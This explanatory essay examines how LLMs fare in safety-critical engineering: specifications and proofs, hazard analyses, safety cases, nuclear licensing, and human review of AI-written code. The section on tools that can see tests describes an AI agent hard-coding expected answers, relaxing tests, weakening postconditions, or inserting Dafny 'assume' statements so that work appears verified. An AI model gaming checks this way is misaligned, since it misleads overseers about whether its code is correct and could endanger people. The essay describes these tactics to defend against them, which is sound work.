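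*If the controller shuts the reactor down, at least two sensors read too high.*

A controller that never shuts down satisfies the requirement that it shut down only when two sensors read too high. The requirement must also say that the controller shuts down whenever two sensors read too high.

Engineers can catch such errors by testing the requirement on incorrect outputs. For example, a sound requirement should reject a case in which A and B are high and the reactor keeps running. Vempaty and colleagues describe Post2Exe, an automated check of this kind that turns a postcondition into a program and runs it on both correct and incorrect outputs. For the yes-or-no vote, 16 trials would cover every case, since each of the eight rows would be tested with a shutdown and without one.

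The researchers' own pipeline rejects any component whose postcondition does not refer to the specification. Even so, of the programs that passed every formal check, 11.48 percent in one set of Rust problems and 14.82 percent in another failed tests that the model had not seen. Wrong or weak specifications probably account for many of these failures, though the researchers warn that a failed test alone does not identify the cause.

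*Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (Wang, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) studied requirements closer to safety-critical work, from nine Lockheed Martin aerospace systems. One of these, a monitor for triple-redundant signals, resembles the reactor's vote. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received each plain-language requirement with the C code, wrote a half-formal version that a person could read, and then turned this into assertions for a bounded model checker. Claude and the checker together gave the right verdict for 46.5 percent of the requirements, about as many as an established NASA tool, with fewer false alarms.

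Many of the calculations were also too complex for the existing formal tools, so the LLM did not cause every failure. But the models sometimes misread a requirement, and the researchers conclude that human monitoring remains critical. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so a current model would probably misread fewer requirements.

In the experiment, the LLM saw the code while it wrote the assertions. This would be risky in practice because the LLM could copy a mistake from the code into the assertions, just as it could when deriving requirements from existing code. It needed the variable names, but a list of the variables and their meanings could provide those instead of the code.

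Requirements also change during a project, and a proof against the old version may not hold for the new one. In *Workflow-Level Design Principles for Trustworthy GenAI in Automotive System Engineering*, Cheng, Liao and colleagues (2026) used LLMs to compare two versions of a car-industry standard, each more than 100 pages long. Using a single prompt for the whole comparison missed many changes. Going section by section and combining the answers of three models worked better, but still found only 79 percent of the matching sections in the old version. Conventional text-comparison checks then removed many of the wrong matches. The researchers say their checks flag likely errors for engineers but do not eliminate them.

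*Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (İşcan, 2026) shows that even a check that works as intended can let a false statement through. In the experiment, a small LLM used a written requirement to propose a plan stating which sensor measurement a machine should use and which direction counts as positive. With a pressure sensor, the wrong direction would make rising pressure look like falling pressure. A conventional program released the plan only if both choices followed from the text. On 22 tasks without a valid answer, the LLM invented a complete plan 21 times, and the program rejected all 21. None of the 83 plans the program released in the main experiment was wrong, but one of 146 was wrong in later trials.

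The program could also ask a user for a missing fact. When İşcan supplied wrong answers, the program released the wrong settings in 169 of 431 cases. It could not detect these errors because it checks only whether a setting follows from the words it is given, not whether those words are true.

Engineers can reduce the gap by defining the requirement themselves. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) proposes this for protocols that keep several computers in agreement. Experts define the safety properties beforehand, and an AI agent designs the protocol, writes a formal model of it and constructs the proof. The researchers still have to check by hand that the model matches the intended protocol. Shared definitions reduce that work because people need to check them only once.

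For the reactor, engineers would write and review the few lines that define the vote, and the LLM would write the code and proof. A reviewer can read those few lines far more carefully than several hundred lines of code. The list of hazards can't be checked this way, because there is no formal requirement that a proof could show it meets.

### When the tool can see the tests

Most projects will still rely on tests for much of their code, and tests are weaker evidence if the LLM has access to them. Suppose engineers test the 16-bit version of the controller on 1,000 sets of readings. An LLM with access to the test file could write a program that stores the 1,000 expected answers and does nothing for any other input. The program would pass every test but almost never shut the reactor down when it should.

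The eight-row table does not have this weakness, because a program that memorises all eight answers computes the vote correctly. Cheating is possible only when the tests are a sample, because engineers can use a sample to judge the other cases only if nobody has fitted the code to it. The earlier calculation, in which 1,000 correct results ruled out error rates above roughly 3 in 1,000, also holds only if nobody has fitted the code to the tests.

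Crude memorising would be easy to spot in a short function. A more likely problem is an LLM agent that adjusts a special case until a failing test passes, or relaxes the test itself. A team that checks only whether the tests passed would count the code as working in either case.

An LLM that writes the tests for its own code can mislead engineers even without cheating. If it misreads "at least two sensors" as "more than two", it may put the same mistake into both the code and the tests, and the tests will still pass.

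The remedy is for someone else to write the tests from the requirement, without having seen the code, and to withhold them from the tool. The agent should be unable to open or change the test files. Each reported failure still gives the agent some information about the tests, and after fifty rounds the code may become tailored to the hidden tests too. A team can therefore keep back a final set and run it once, when the code is finished. If the code fails, the team needs new tests for the next attempt. A second LLM could draft them from the requirement alone, preferably one not closely related to the first.

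Proofs need similar protection. An LLM that is allowed to edit the postcondition can weaken it until the proof succeeds. It can also use Dafny's `assume` statement, which makes the verifier accept a claim without proof. Engineers should lock the file that contains the requirement and have a conventional script search the finished proof for such assumptions.

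## How good are AI-written hazard analyses and safety arguments?

An engineer can check every entry on an LLM's hazard list. If the list includes a failed cooling pump, the engineer can find the pump on the plant drawings and work out what happens when it stops. But checking the entries doesn't show whether the list is missing a hazard, because there is no complete list to compare it with. Reviewing a safety case has the same weakness, since a reviewer can examine every claim and still overlook an objection that nobody raised.

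### Estimating what is missing

Engineers can at least estimate how many hazards are missing by comparing two lists. Biologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then check how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose two analysts study the reactor separately. The first finds 30 hazards, the second finds 25, and 20 hazards are on both lists. The second analyst therefore found two-thirds of the first analyst's hazards. If that is the second analyst's success rate for hazards in general, the 25 are about two-thirds of all the hazards there are, and the total is:

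30 × 25 / 20 = 37.5

Together the analysts found 35 different hazards (30 + 25 − 20), so two or three are probably still missing.

Now suppose both analysts ask the same LLM for ideas. They again list 30 and 25 hazards, but this time 24 are on both lists.

| | On both lists | Found in total | Estimated total | Share apparently found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent analysts | 20 | 35 | 37.5 | 93% |
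| Analysts using the same LLM | 24 | 31 | 31.25 | 99% |

The second pair found four fewer hazards but appear to have found nearly all the hazards there are. If the first estimate is right, they found only about 83 percent. The method is to treat agreement between analysts as a sign of completeness, which is justified only if they work independently.

Human analysts are never fully independent either. Two who trained at the same company may miss the same things, and some hazards are obvious to everyone. Both effects increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. Hazards that neither analyst could have thought of don't affect the estimate, so it is best treated as a minimum. A large gap is a good reason to keep looking, but a small gap is only weak evidence that few hazards were missed.

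Giving each analyst a different LLM should help, but perhaps less than hoped, because different models may miss the same hazards. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) tested five models, including ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1, on 60 scenarios with sensor readings. The models almost always recognised a single reading above its limit. Iqbal reports that all five consistently failed to give a precautionary warning when several readings were high but within their limits, though the failure may not have been total, since scores on one question ranged up to 0.592. Some of these models date from 2024, and monitoring sensors is a different task from listing hazards. Still, a slightly weak coolant flow and a slightly rich mixture could each be safe in the reactor but dangerous together, and several LLMs might all leave out that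 combination.

Long before LLMs, chemical engineers had a method that partly solves the problem of checking whether a hazard analysis is complete. In a hazard and operability study, a team divides the plant into sections and considers a fixed set of deviations for each, such as "no flow" or "more pressure". With 12 sections and seven deviations, there are 84 questions. An LLM could draft the answers, and a simple script could confirm that none is blank. However, an answer can still be wrong, and a combination of two small deviations may not fit under any single question.

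### The NASA survey

Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, looked for scientific evidence that LLMs can help with safety cases. Both work on safety-critical aircraft systems at NASA's Langley Research Center. They found 14 works, including four preprints and two theses. Seven proposed using an LLM to write all or part of a safety argument, six to look for "defeaters" (objections that would undermine a claim), and four to translate parts of an argument into a formal language for other analyses.

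Only eight of the 14 works described a study of how well the LLM did the job. Graydon and Lehman sort these studies into three kinds, and some works used more than one.

- Knowledge checks quiz the LLM about the notations that engineers use to draw safety arguments. One team asked 13 such questions, including how many elements a goal structure has. Graydon and Lehman object that the answers are in manuals online. They also think that these tests confuse the diagram with the argument it represents.
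- Replication checks test whether the LLM can reproduce an argument or a set of defeaters that people have already written. The examples came from papers published before the models' training data ended, so the LLM may just have been repeating them. They were also small academic examples, which leave out much of what aircraft certification requires, and nobody had shown that they were good examples to copy.
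- Comparative studies score several LLMs or prompts, usually against something that people wrote. They can help to refine a technique, but the best of several models may still not be good enough.

One of the replication checks they criticise is in *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024). GPT-3.5 was given claims from two safety cases, one at a time, and asked to find defeaters for each. One case covers the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beam, and the other covers a drone's battery. Of the 123 defeaters people had already identified in the two cases, GPT-3.5 fully matched more than half, partly matched more than a third and missed 17.

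The objection about training data applies to the collider's safety case, which was already public. It is weaker for the drone's safety case because the research team had only recently written it, but that case had just six claims.

The 17 misses are more informative than the success rate. GPT-3.5 struggled with defeaters that question an unstated assumption. For example, one claim about the collider depends on monitoring a 10 MHz signal, and the human analysts asked whether that was the right signal to monitor. For the reactor, a similar question is whether pressure rises early enough to give a useful warning. An analyst who missed that question could list every way a pressure sensor can fail and still approve an unsafe design. GPT-3.5 also made some useful suggestions, including that birds might attack the drone, which does happen. It is now an old model, so its success rate is weak evidence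 of how current models perform.

Graydon and Lehman end with 14 open questions about the effects of using LLMs, which cover:

- the design of the system and the oversight of that design;
- the evidence, including whether engineers would cite it well, look for more when they need it, notice evidence against a claim, and recognise when a system's quirks call for a different kind;
- the argument, including whether it would be readable, familiar to its readers, in line with best practice and detailed enough, and whether anyone would notice counterarguments;
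- the assessment of the argument and the total cost of certification.

They also ask what researchers should compare an LLM with. If a model has learned common patterns of defeaters from published cases, a printed checklist of those patterns might help analysts just as much. They also doubt that an LLM saves much effort, because it mostly reduces typing and the hard part of a safety argument is the thinking.

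Graydon and Lehman conclude that the studies so far had not shown LLMs to be effective, that LLMs might reduce safety or fail to lower costs, and that such tools remain "experimental". This was a fair judgement of the evidence in early 2025, but it does not show that LLMs do the work badly. They come closer to claiming that when they call LLM output "BS", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of text produced without regard for truth. That is a good reason to check each entry on an LLM's hazard list, but entries produced this way can still be useful.

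### Risk ratings for 3,000 car hazards

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest newer experiment, meets two of NASA's criticisms fairly well. It collected 3,000 hazard records that certified safety engineers had written for real development work on industrial car projects, so the models had probably not seen them in training. The researchers have since released the data, so later models may be trained on it.

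All the records concern one malfunction, in which the car produces drive force that the driver did not ask for. The situations vary by road, weather, speed and traffic. For each situation, an LLM had to describe the hazardous event, the resulting harm and the people at risk. It then had to rate three things under ISO 26262:

- severity, or how badly people could be hurt;
- exposure, or how likely the situation is in normal driving;
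- controllability, or how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm.

A fixed table in the standard converts these ratings into an ASIL, the car industry's safety integrity level. The lowest result, QM, means ordinary quality management is enough.

Wu and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 1,000 of the records. Each model received three worked examples with every case. GPT-5.5 had the best overall score for the ASIL, but it matched the engineers' answer in only 41.5 percent of cases. Its macro-F1, an average score from 0 to 1 that counts rare levels as much as common ones, was 0.261. A short program with a few fixed rules scored 0.171 and beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. On controllability, it beat 13.

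The models rated some hazards too high and others too low, and the low ratings are more dangerous. In one example, a pedestrian is crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that is already slowing down. The engineers thought the driver could easily avoid an accident and assigned ASIL B, while the model assigned ASIL D, the strictest level. That mistake would waste money but not endanger anyone. But the models rated 14.9 percent of the hazards that the engineers had placed at ASIL A, B or C as QM, and a team that accepted those ratings would drop the special safety requirements for these hazards. The figure rose to 41.0 percent when the researchers asked the models to write out their reasoning first.

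The engineers are a reasonable standard of comparison because two of them reviewed each record independently and agreed on about 90 percent of the annotations. A senior colleague settled the rest.

The scores for the written descriptions are harder to interpret. Another LLM graded the descriptions against the engineers' versions, and its grades agreed closely with experts' grades on a sample of 180 outputs. Most models did almost perfectly at naming the people at risk, but the best score for the chain of events leading to the accident was 0.200 out of 1. Wu and colleagues write that the models generally do well at generating hazardous events, which is hard to reconcile with that score. The grading may partly explain the low score. In one printed example, the engineers' description mentions a downhill road but the scenario shown with it does not mention a slope, so the model may have lost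 marks for omitting a detail it was never given.

Even so, the experiment does not test completeness. The researchers told each model the malfunction and the situation, so no model had to find a hazard that people had not already listed. They also did not include a group of people working with checklists. The closest substitute was the rule-based program, which did better than many of the LLMs on two of the three ratings.

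### Using LLMs to find objections

LLMs look more useful as a source of extra objections to a safety case that people have written. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) describes a tool that generates these objections, called defeaters, for engineers to consider. Three reviewers judged only about 5 percent of 171 defeaters to be beyond repair, for instance because they were irrelevant or incoherent. In a separate study, eight practitioners used the tool while developing safety cases and adopted about 32 percent of its suggestions. They found it especially helpful as a check after their own first pass.

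About 23 percent of the defeaters came only from people and about 30 percent only from the LLM. If these are shares of all the defeaters found, both found the other 47 percent. Of every 100 defeaters found, people then found 70 and the LLM found 77. The formula used for the two hazard lists gives an estimated total of about 115 (70 × 77 / 47). This rough estimate suggests that people and the LLM each find defeaters the other misses, and that both together still miss some.

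Viger argues that this use is fairly safe because a false objection creates false doubt, not false confidence. An engineer who investigates a problem that doesn't exist loses time, whereas one who accepts a false claim of safety may approve a dangerous system. The argument holds as long as people keep looking for defeaters themselves. If they stop when the LLM has no more suggestions, they can become falsely confident that no defeaters remain. The study has no comparison with people using a checklist, so Graydon and Lehman's criticism on this point still stands.

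### Writing and reviewing whole safety cases

The evidence on complete safety arguments is weaker. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) compared safety cases written by GPT-4o with human-written ones for the same products. In two published collections, 99 and 75 percent of the elements in the human versions matched an element in GPT-4o's. The links between elements matched much less well, with scores of 0.18 and 0.50 out of 1. Ikhwantri and Marijan conclude that the LLM captures content more reliably than structure.

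The first half of that conclusion is doubtful. The formula pairs each human element with the most suitable LLM element and sets no minimum similarity for a pair, so a longer LLM version would score well almost automatically. The average text similarity was only about 0.04 in one collection and 0.1 in the other. The link scores are also questionable, because the collections did not record which elements GPT-4o had meant to connect, and the researchers had the model add the links later. The comparison uses only seven human-written cases, which other researchers had already published, so it addresses none of NASA's three criticisms. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these results are also out of date.

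Finished safety cases are hard for people to check. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) notes that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers faced with so much material may concentrate on presentation and neglect the argument. The researchers turned established review criteria into formal rules, built prompts from them and tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on cases from healthcare, cars and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, but the models sometimes made things up or produced comments too general to be useful. The paper concludes that LLMs cannot yet replace human reviewers.

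They scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. A review could score well on all three and still miss a flaw that makes the system dangerous. A more direct test would be to remove an important hazard from a sound safety case and see whether the reviewer notices.

Seldon (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in the Development of Safety Concepts*, used descriptions of real systems, which partly answers the complaint about toy examples. She compared the LLM's hazards, safety goals and requirements with those of experienced engineers, and judged them for relevance, completeness and compliance with safety principles. She recommends LLMs as an aid to engineers, not a replacement.

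NASA's criticisms still apply to much of the field. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 papers on LLMs in safety engineering from 2023 to 2026. Of these, 26 discussed ideas without fully implementing them, and another 38 relied mainly on prompts. Recurring problems included missed rare hazards, duplicate entries and weak countermeasures. Many evaluations used public or small examples.

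Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose testing LLMs on unpublished medical devices against experts' lists. They would measure coverage, unsupported claims and review effort. They aim to improve coverage and show reviewers what remains uncertain, not to prove that a list is complete. The plan is sensible, but a comparison group would make it much more informative. For instance, two groups of analysts could spend the same number of hours analysing a plant with a long private record of incidents, one using an LLM and the other a checklist. The researchers could then count the hazards behind those incidents that each group missed and assess how serious they were.

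### The dispute over nuclear licensing

The debate over LLMs and safety documents has become most public in the American nuclear industry. The Department of Energy authorises certain demonstration reactors, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial ones. Both require long safety documents.

Idaho National Laboratory (2025) announced in July that it would use a Microsoft tool to generate engineering and safety analysis reports for either process. According to the announcement, the tool only assembles documents for people to verify and performs no analyses itself. Nine days later, *ORNL, INL make deals on AI for nuclear licensing* (American Nuclear Society, 2025) reported that the Department of Energy was bringing its laboratories together with technology companies to develop such tools. It also reported a new 18-month limit on licensing commercial reactor designs.

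The laboratory's later trial of the tool supports AI-written safety analysis less than its title suggests. A preliminary safety analysis includes the hazard and accident analyses, but Sinha Roy and colleagues had the tool write only the first chapter, which describes the plant and site and summarizes the safety case. They called the result an "acceptable technical first draft", but this judgment therefore applies only to descriptive text, most of which an engineer can check against the design documents.

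The U.S. Department of Energy made a stronger claim in March 2026 about Gordian, the Everstar tool that produced the 208 pages of licensing documents. It said that Gordian had "comprehensively identified missing or incomplete information" needed for an NRC application. This is plausible because the NRC publishes guidance on what an application must contain, and a tool can compare a document with that guidance section by section. But no such guidance lists every hazard of a new reactor, so finding a missing hazard is much harder than finding a gap in an application. The department also said that a scoring system for Gordian's performance was still in development, so it had no standard way to measure the tool when it made the claim.

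The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, opposes these projects. Its report *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) covers the risks of generative AI in nuclear licensing. The institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* cites that report and calls on the federal government to ban generative AI wherever safety is at stake in permitting. It argues that LLMs often give inaccurate results, invent information and overgeneralise scientific findings, and that even tiny errors can have catastrophic consequences in a nuclear plant.

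The Idaho trial offers some support for this. A tool that was only supposed to assemble documents gave a permitted leak rate for the containment building that was nearly double the correct figure. But an engineer could catch that error by looking up the number, so it supports checking every figure more than it supports a ban.

Guerra's own objection is harder to answer. She supports nuclear energy, and in the AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants* she says it is safe because "we spend a lot of time doing the licensing" and learn from what goes wrong. This suggests that the slow work of preparing the documents itself makes plants safer. An analyst who writes the description of a cooling system has to work out how the system behaves, and may notice a hazard that they might miss when correcting a fluent draft. Graydon and Lehman similarly warn that automation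 could make it more tempting to cut the necessary thinking short.

In the July 2025 announcement, Microsoft answers that automating routine work frees experts for the complex problems. That could also be true, if the experts get the time. An experiment could settle much of this disagreement by having one group of analysts start from scratch and another start from an AI draft, then counting the hazards each group finds. The Idaho team instead asked how much effort a draft would save.

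The two sides also disagree about how extensively the department wants to use AI. In the AI Now Institute's *Atoms for Algorithms*, Khlaaf says a set of presentation slides shows an even more ambitious use of AI than earlier announcements, including eliminating human intervention. In its March 2026 announcement, the department instead promises that experts will design, AI will accelerate and experts will validate.

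The NRC's view matters most for commercial reactors, because it decides whether an application is good enough. Neither the laboratory's announcement nor the department's includes a statement from the NRC. NRC staff use an internal chatbot, but that does not mean the agency accepts AI-written safety analyses. An NRC decision on a real application, with the reviewers' questions and corrections, would be much better evidence than praise from the organisations that developed or sponsored the tools.

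The department's team plans to add a reviewing agent that checks AI-written documents against NRC guidance before anyone submits them. This could catch missing sections and inconsistent figures with little effort. But if the agent runs on the same model as the writing tool, its finding no problems in the draft is weak evidence that no hazard is missing.

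## Do human reviewers catch the tool's mistakes?

When neither a proof nor another program can settle whether an AI tool's output is right, a person has to review it. That review protects people only if the engineer in responsible charge notices the errors. In one recent experiment, programmers who could read, run and edit an AI agent's code corrected only 28 of its 71 hidden defects.

### Why people overlook a machine's errors

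Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output and miss its errors, leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice, as an engineer would by copying the false leak rate from the Idaho draft. In an error of omission, the bigger danger with a hazard list, someone overlooks a problem because the machine's output did not include it.

In their classic review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that people monitor automation poorly when they have several tasks and manual work competes for their attention. They attribute this to how attention works rather than to carelessness, and experts are susceptible too.

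Too little work may also be a problem. Young and Stanton propose in *Attention and automation* that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when the workload falls, so someone who only watches a machine is less able to respond when it fails. Such a reviewer needs more to do, whereas one who is overloaded needs less to read. Someone who approves AI-written code all day could have both problems, with thousands of lines to read and little to decide.

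Reviewers are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. Suppose 3 in 1,000 of an LLM's functions are faulty and a reviewer reads 20 a day. The reviewer will see a faulty function about once every 17 working days, and each day without one gives them a reason to read less closely. That is a sensible way to save effort in most work, but the purpose of reviewing a shutdown system is to catch those rare faults.

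The strength of automation bias among professionals is less clear. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake. When experts did tasks similar to their usual work, the bias was much weaker or absent. Similarly, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested people's responses to wrong AI advice on easy cases and estimated that 18.2 percent of the general public would follow it, compared with 8.3 percent of cadets at the US military academy.

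Whether reviewers correct mistakes depends on the effort required as well as their expertise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. Engineers have a much greater stake in the result than crowd workers do, but they also have deadlines, and correcting a safety document can take days.

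### A test with hidden defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment with the 71 defects, reported in *Looks Fine to Me*. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each, and an AI agent wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a fault that made the supplied checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a fault that the checks did not reveal. Participants knew from the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality, and therefore that passing them did not prove the code was correct.

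Participants missed 43 of the hidden defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor reason to accept work. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a little more informative, averaging 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. They also spent longer on tasks where they caught the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8), though some of that time must have gone into repairing it.

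Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners corrected 17 percent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The type of defect mattered even more than programming skill. Success ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another, so a single catch rate can't summarize how well a reviewer finds defects.

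Participants in the experiment corrected 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This suggests that a failure makes people more careful only briefly, but one more catch in the smaller group would have doubled its rate. The published totals also disagree slightly, since these two groups contain 13 catches and the overall rate that Dissanayake and colleagues give for the same tasks implies 14.

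The tasks were small and done in a laboratory, and the participants were not safety engineers. The study also had no human-written code for comparison, so the same people might have missed just as many defects in a colleague's code.

Earlier experiments with older models give mixed results. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) summarises several. In a study of 47 people by Perry and colleagues, those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code on four of five tasks but rated it as more secure. Another study, with 58 people, found only marginal differences on a single task in C. In a third, with 25 people, the assistant improved security on the harder of two problems.

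### Does using the tool wear away the skill to check it?

If skilled programmers catch more defects, a tool that erodes their skill also weakens the review. Dissanayake and colleagues cite Bainbridge's 1983 argument that people who stop doing a job lose the experience they need to step in when the machine fails, which Bainbridge called one of the "ironies of automation."

Recent experiments give conflicting results on whether AI has this effect, and most measure learning over hours or days. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that professional software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17 percent lower on a later quiz and did not finish significantly faster. It also reports a supervised trial of 211 people in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of that gain remained a week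 later.

How people used the AI may explain the difference. In the trial with the positive result, those who asked for explanations gained most, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it. The engineers who kept learning also tended to engage with the material instead of delegating the work. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the more motivated ones may have chosen better. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has a similar problem. People who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, but weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

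None of these experiments followed experienced engineers for years, though that is the most important case here. The people who now review a firm's shutdown code learned by writing such code. If their successors only ever correct an LLM's drafts, the firm may not notice the loss of skill until the older engineers have retired.

### Twice as much to review

Participants in the laboratory reviewed one function at a time, but at work the output accumulates. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging accepts it into the product.

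By April 2026 the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

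The percentages understate the growth in unreviewed changes because the total number of changes also grew. For every 100 changes before the goal, there were about 310 at the end. If the shares refer to the same periods, the number that nobody reviewed rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, so people were doing more careful reviewing than before but still fell far behind the volume of changes.

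Yet the share of changes that the company merged stayed roughly flat, and the share that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, because developers would have had to undo more of the AI-written code if it had often broken the product in obvious ways.

The same rates are a poor measure of how well people reviewed. A reviewer who approves everything produces a high merge rate. A revert happens only if someone notices the fault. Customers of an online service may do so within hours, but the overflow in the reactor's controller would have no effect until the pressure neared the top of the sensor's range. He and colleagues warn that both measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

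Evidence from other projects does not show that reviewers are especially lax with AI-written code. At the same company, AI-written changes drew about 9 percent more human comments than comparable ones and took 20 percent longer to get through review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of five coding agents drew more comments than human-written changes did, although developers merged the agents' changes faster. However, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 percent of merged open-source changes that people had made with AI received no outside review or comment.

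*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, may help reconcile these findings. Human comments per thousand lines fell for all types of change, including those without detectable AI use. Reviewers seem to be short of time for all changes rather than careless about those made with AI.

A team on a safety-critical project cannot skip a prescribed review as easily as a business-software company can. But the standard can only require that somebody carry out and record the review, and a reviewer with twice the usual load can still sign the record after a hurried review.

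### How good does the review have to be?

Imperfect review matters less if the tool makes fewer errors than people do. If engineers make 10 errors in a piece of work and review catches 90 percent, 1 remains. If the tool makes 15 errors in the same work, the same catch rate leaves 1.5. To leave fewer than 1, review must catch more than 14 of the 15, or 93.3 percent.

In general, if people make H errors, review catches a share h of them, and the tool makes T errors, the tool comes out ahead only if review catches more than this share of its errors:

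1 − (H / T) × (1 − h)

With 10 human errors and 90 percent caught, the break-even points are:

| Errors in the tool's draft | Share that review must exceed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 80% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 15 | 93.3% |
| 51 | 98% |

The ratio in the last row comes from the experiment by Perry and colleagues. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), 36 percent of participants with an AI assistant wrote code that was open to an attack through database queries, compared with 7 percent of those without one. The ratio is about five to one, but it compares shares of participants rather than numbers of errors, and the assistant they used is now very old.

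*Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025) found fewer bugs in an LLM's solutions to programming problems than in human ones. But on the hardest problems, some of the LLM's solutions had serious structural faults that the human code lacked.

At the 39 percent catch rate in the Dissanayake experiment, review would leave 1 error only if the tool's draft started with about 1.6. Comparing that rate with the 90 percent catch rate for human work would be unfair, because the 90 percent was an assumption. If reviewers catch the same share of the tool's errors as of a colleague's, the draft that starts with fewer errors ends with fewer. A firm therefore needs to measure both catch rates to find out whether its reviewers miss a larger share of the tool's errors.

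### A second reviewer that is also an AI

A firm whose reviewers fall short of the break-even point can add another, and the cheapest is an LLM. If a person and an LLM each miss 10 percent of errors and their misses are independent, together they miss only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent.

Their misses are unlikely to be independent, because some errors are hard for everyone. If each misses a share p and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is:

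p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p at 0.1 and ρ at 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5 percent. That is over five times the figure for independent reviewers, but it would leave only about 0.8 of the tool's 15 errors, compared with the 1 that remains in the human work. The pair would fail the break-even test only if the correlation rose above about 0.63.

However, this assumes that the person reads as carefully as before. If the person's miss rate rises to 20 percent because the LLM has already approved the code, the two together miss 8 percent of errors at the same correlation. About 1.2 errors remain, and the pair fails.

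*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) gives some idea of which bugs AI reviewers miss. Claude reviewed five Python functions, each with one planted textbook bug, such as a loop that stops one step early, and found all five bugs in every run. When code was wrong only by the conventions of a particular field, detection ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the bug and the model family. One such function called for aircraft maintenance only after both flying hours and cycles had passed their limits, when passing either limit should have been enough.

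Reactor voting logic that wrongly requires three high sensor readings is a very similar bug, and an LLM could not recognise it without the written requirement. Five functions are too few to estimate a rate reliably, but giving the LLM the requirement would probably help more than adding another LLM without it.

An AI reviewer can also rely too heavily on another tool's output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) examines whether LLMs that audit code for security flaws do this with the assurances of static-analysis tools, as people do with automation. A cautious team would therefore have the second model give its own verdict before seeing the first model's.

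### Green's case against relying on oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that if people review poorly, a rule requiring review may fail and also make a bad tool look acceptable. The paper concerns tools such as those that estimate for a judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Green surveyed 41 policies. Some restrict decisions that an algorithm makes alone, some leave the final decision to an official's discretion, and some demand "meaningful" human oversight.

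Green first objects that most evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies require. London police officers using live facial recognition, for instance, judged matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Explaining an algorithm's advice can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

His second objection, which follows from the first, is that the promise of a human check leads agencies to adopt algorithms they would not let decide alone, even though the check does not work. When something goes wrong, the reviewer gets the blame instead of the leaders who chose the system. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work.

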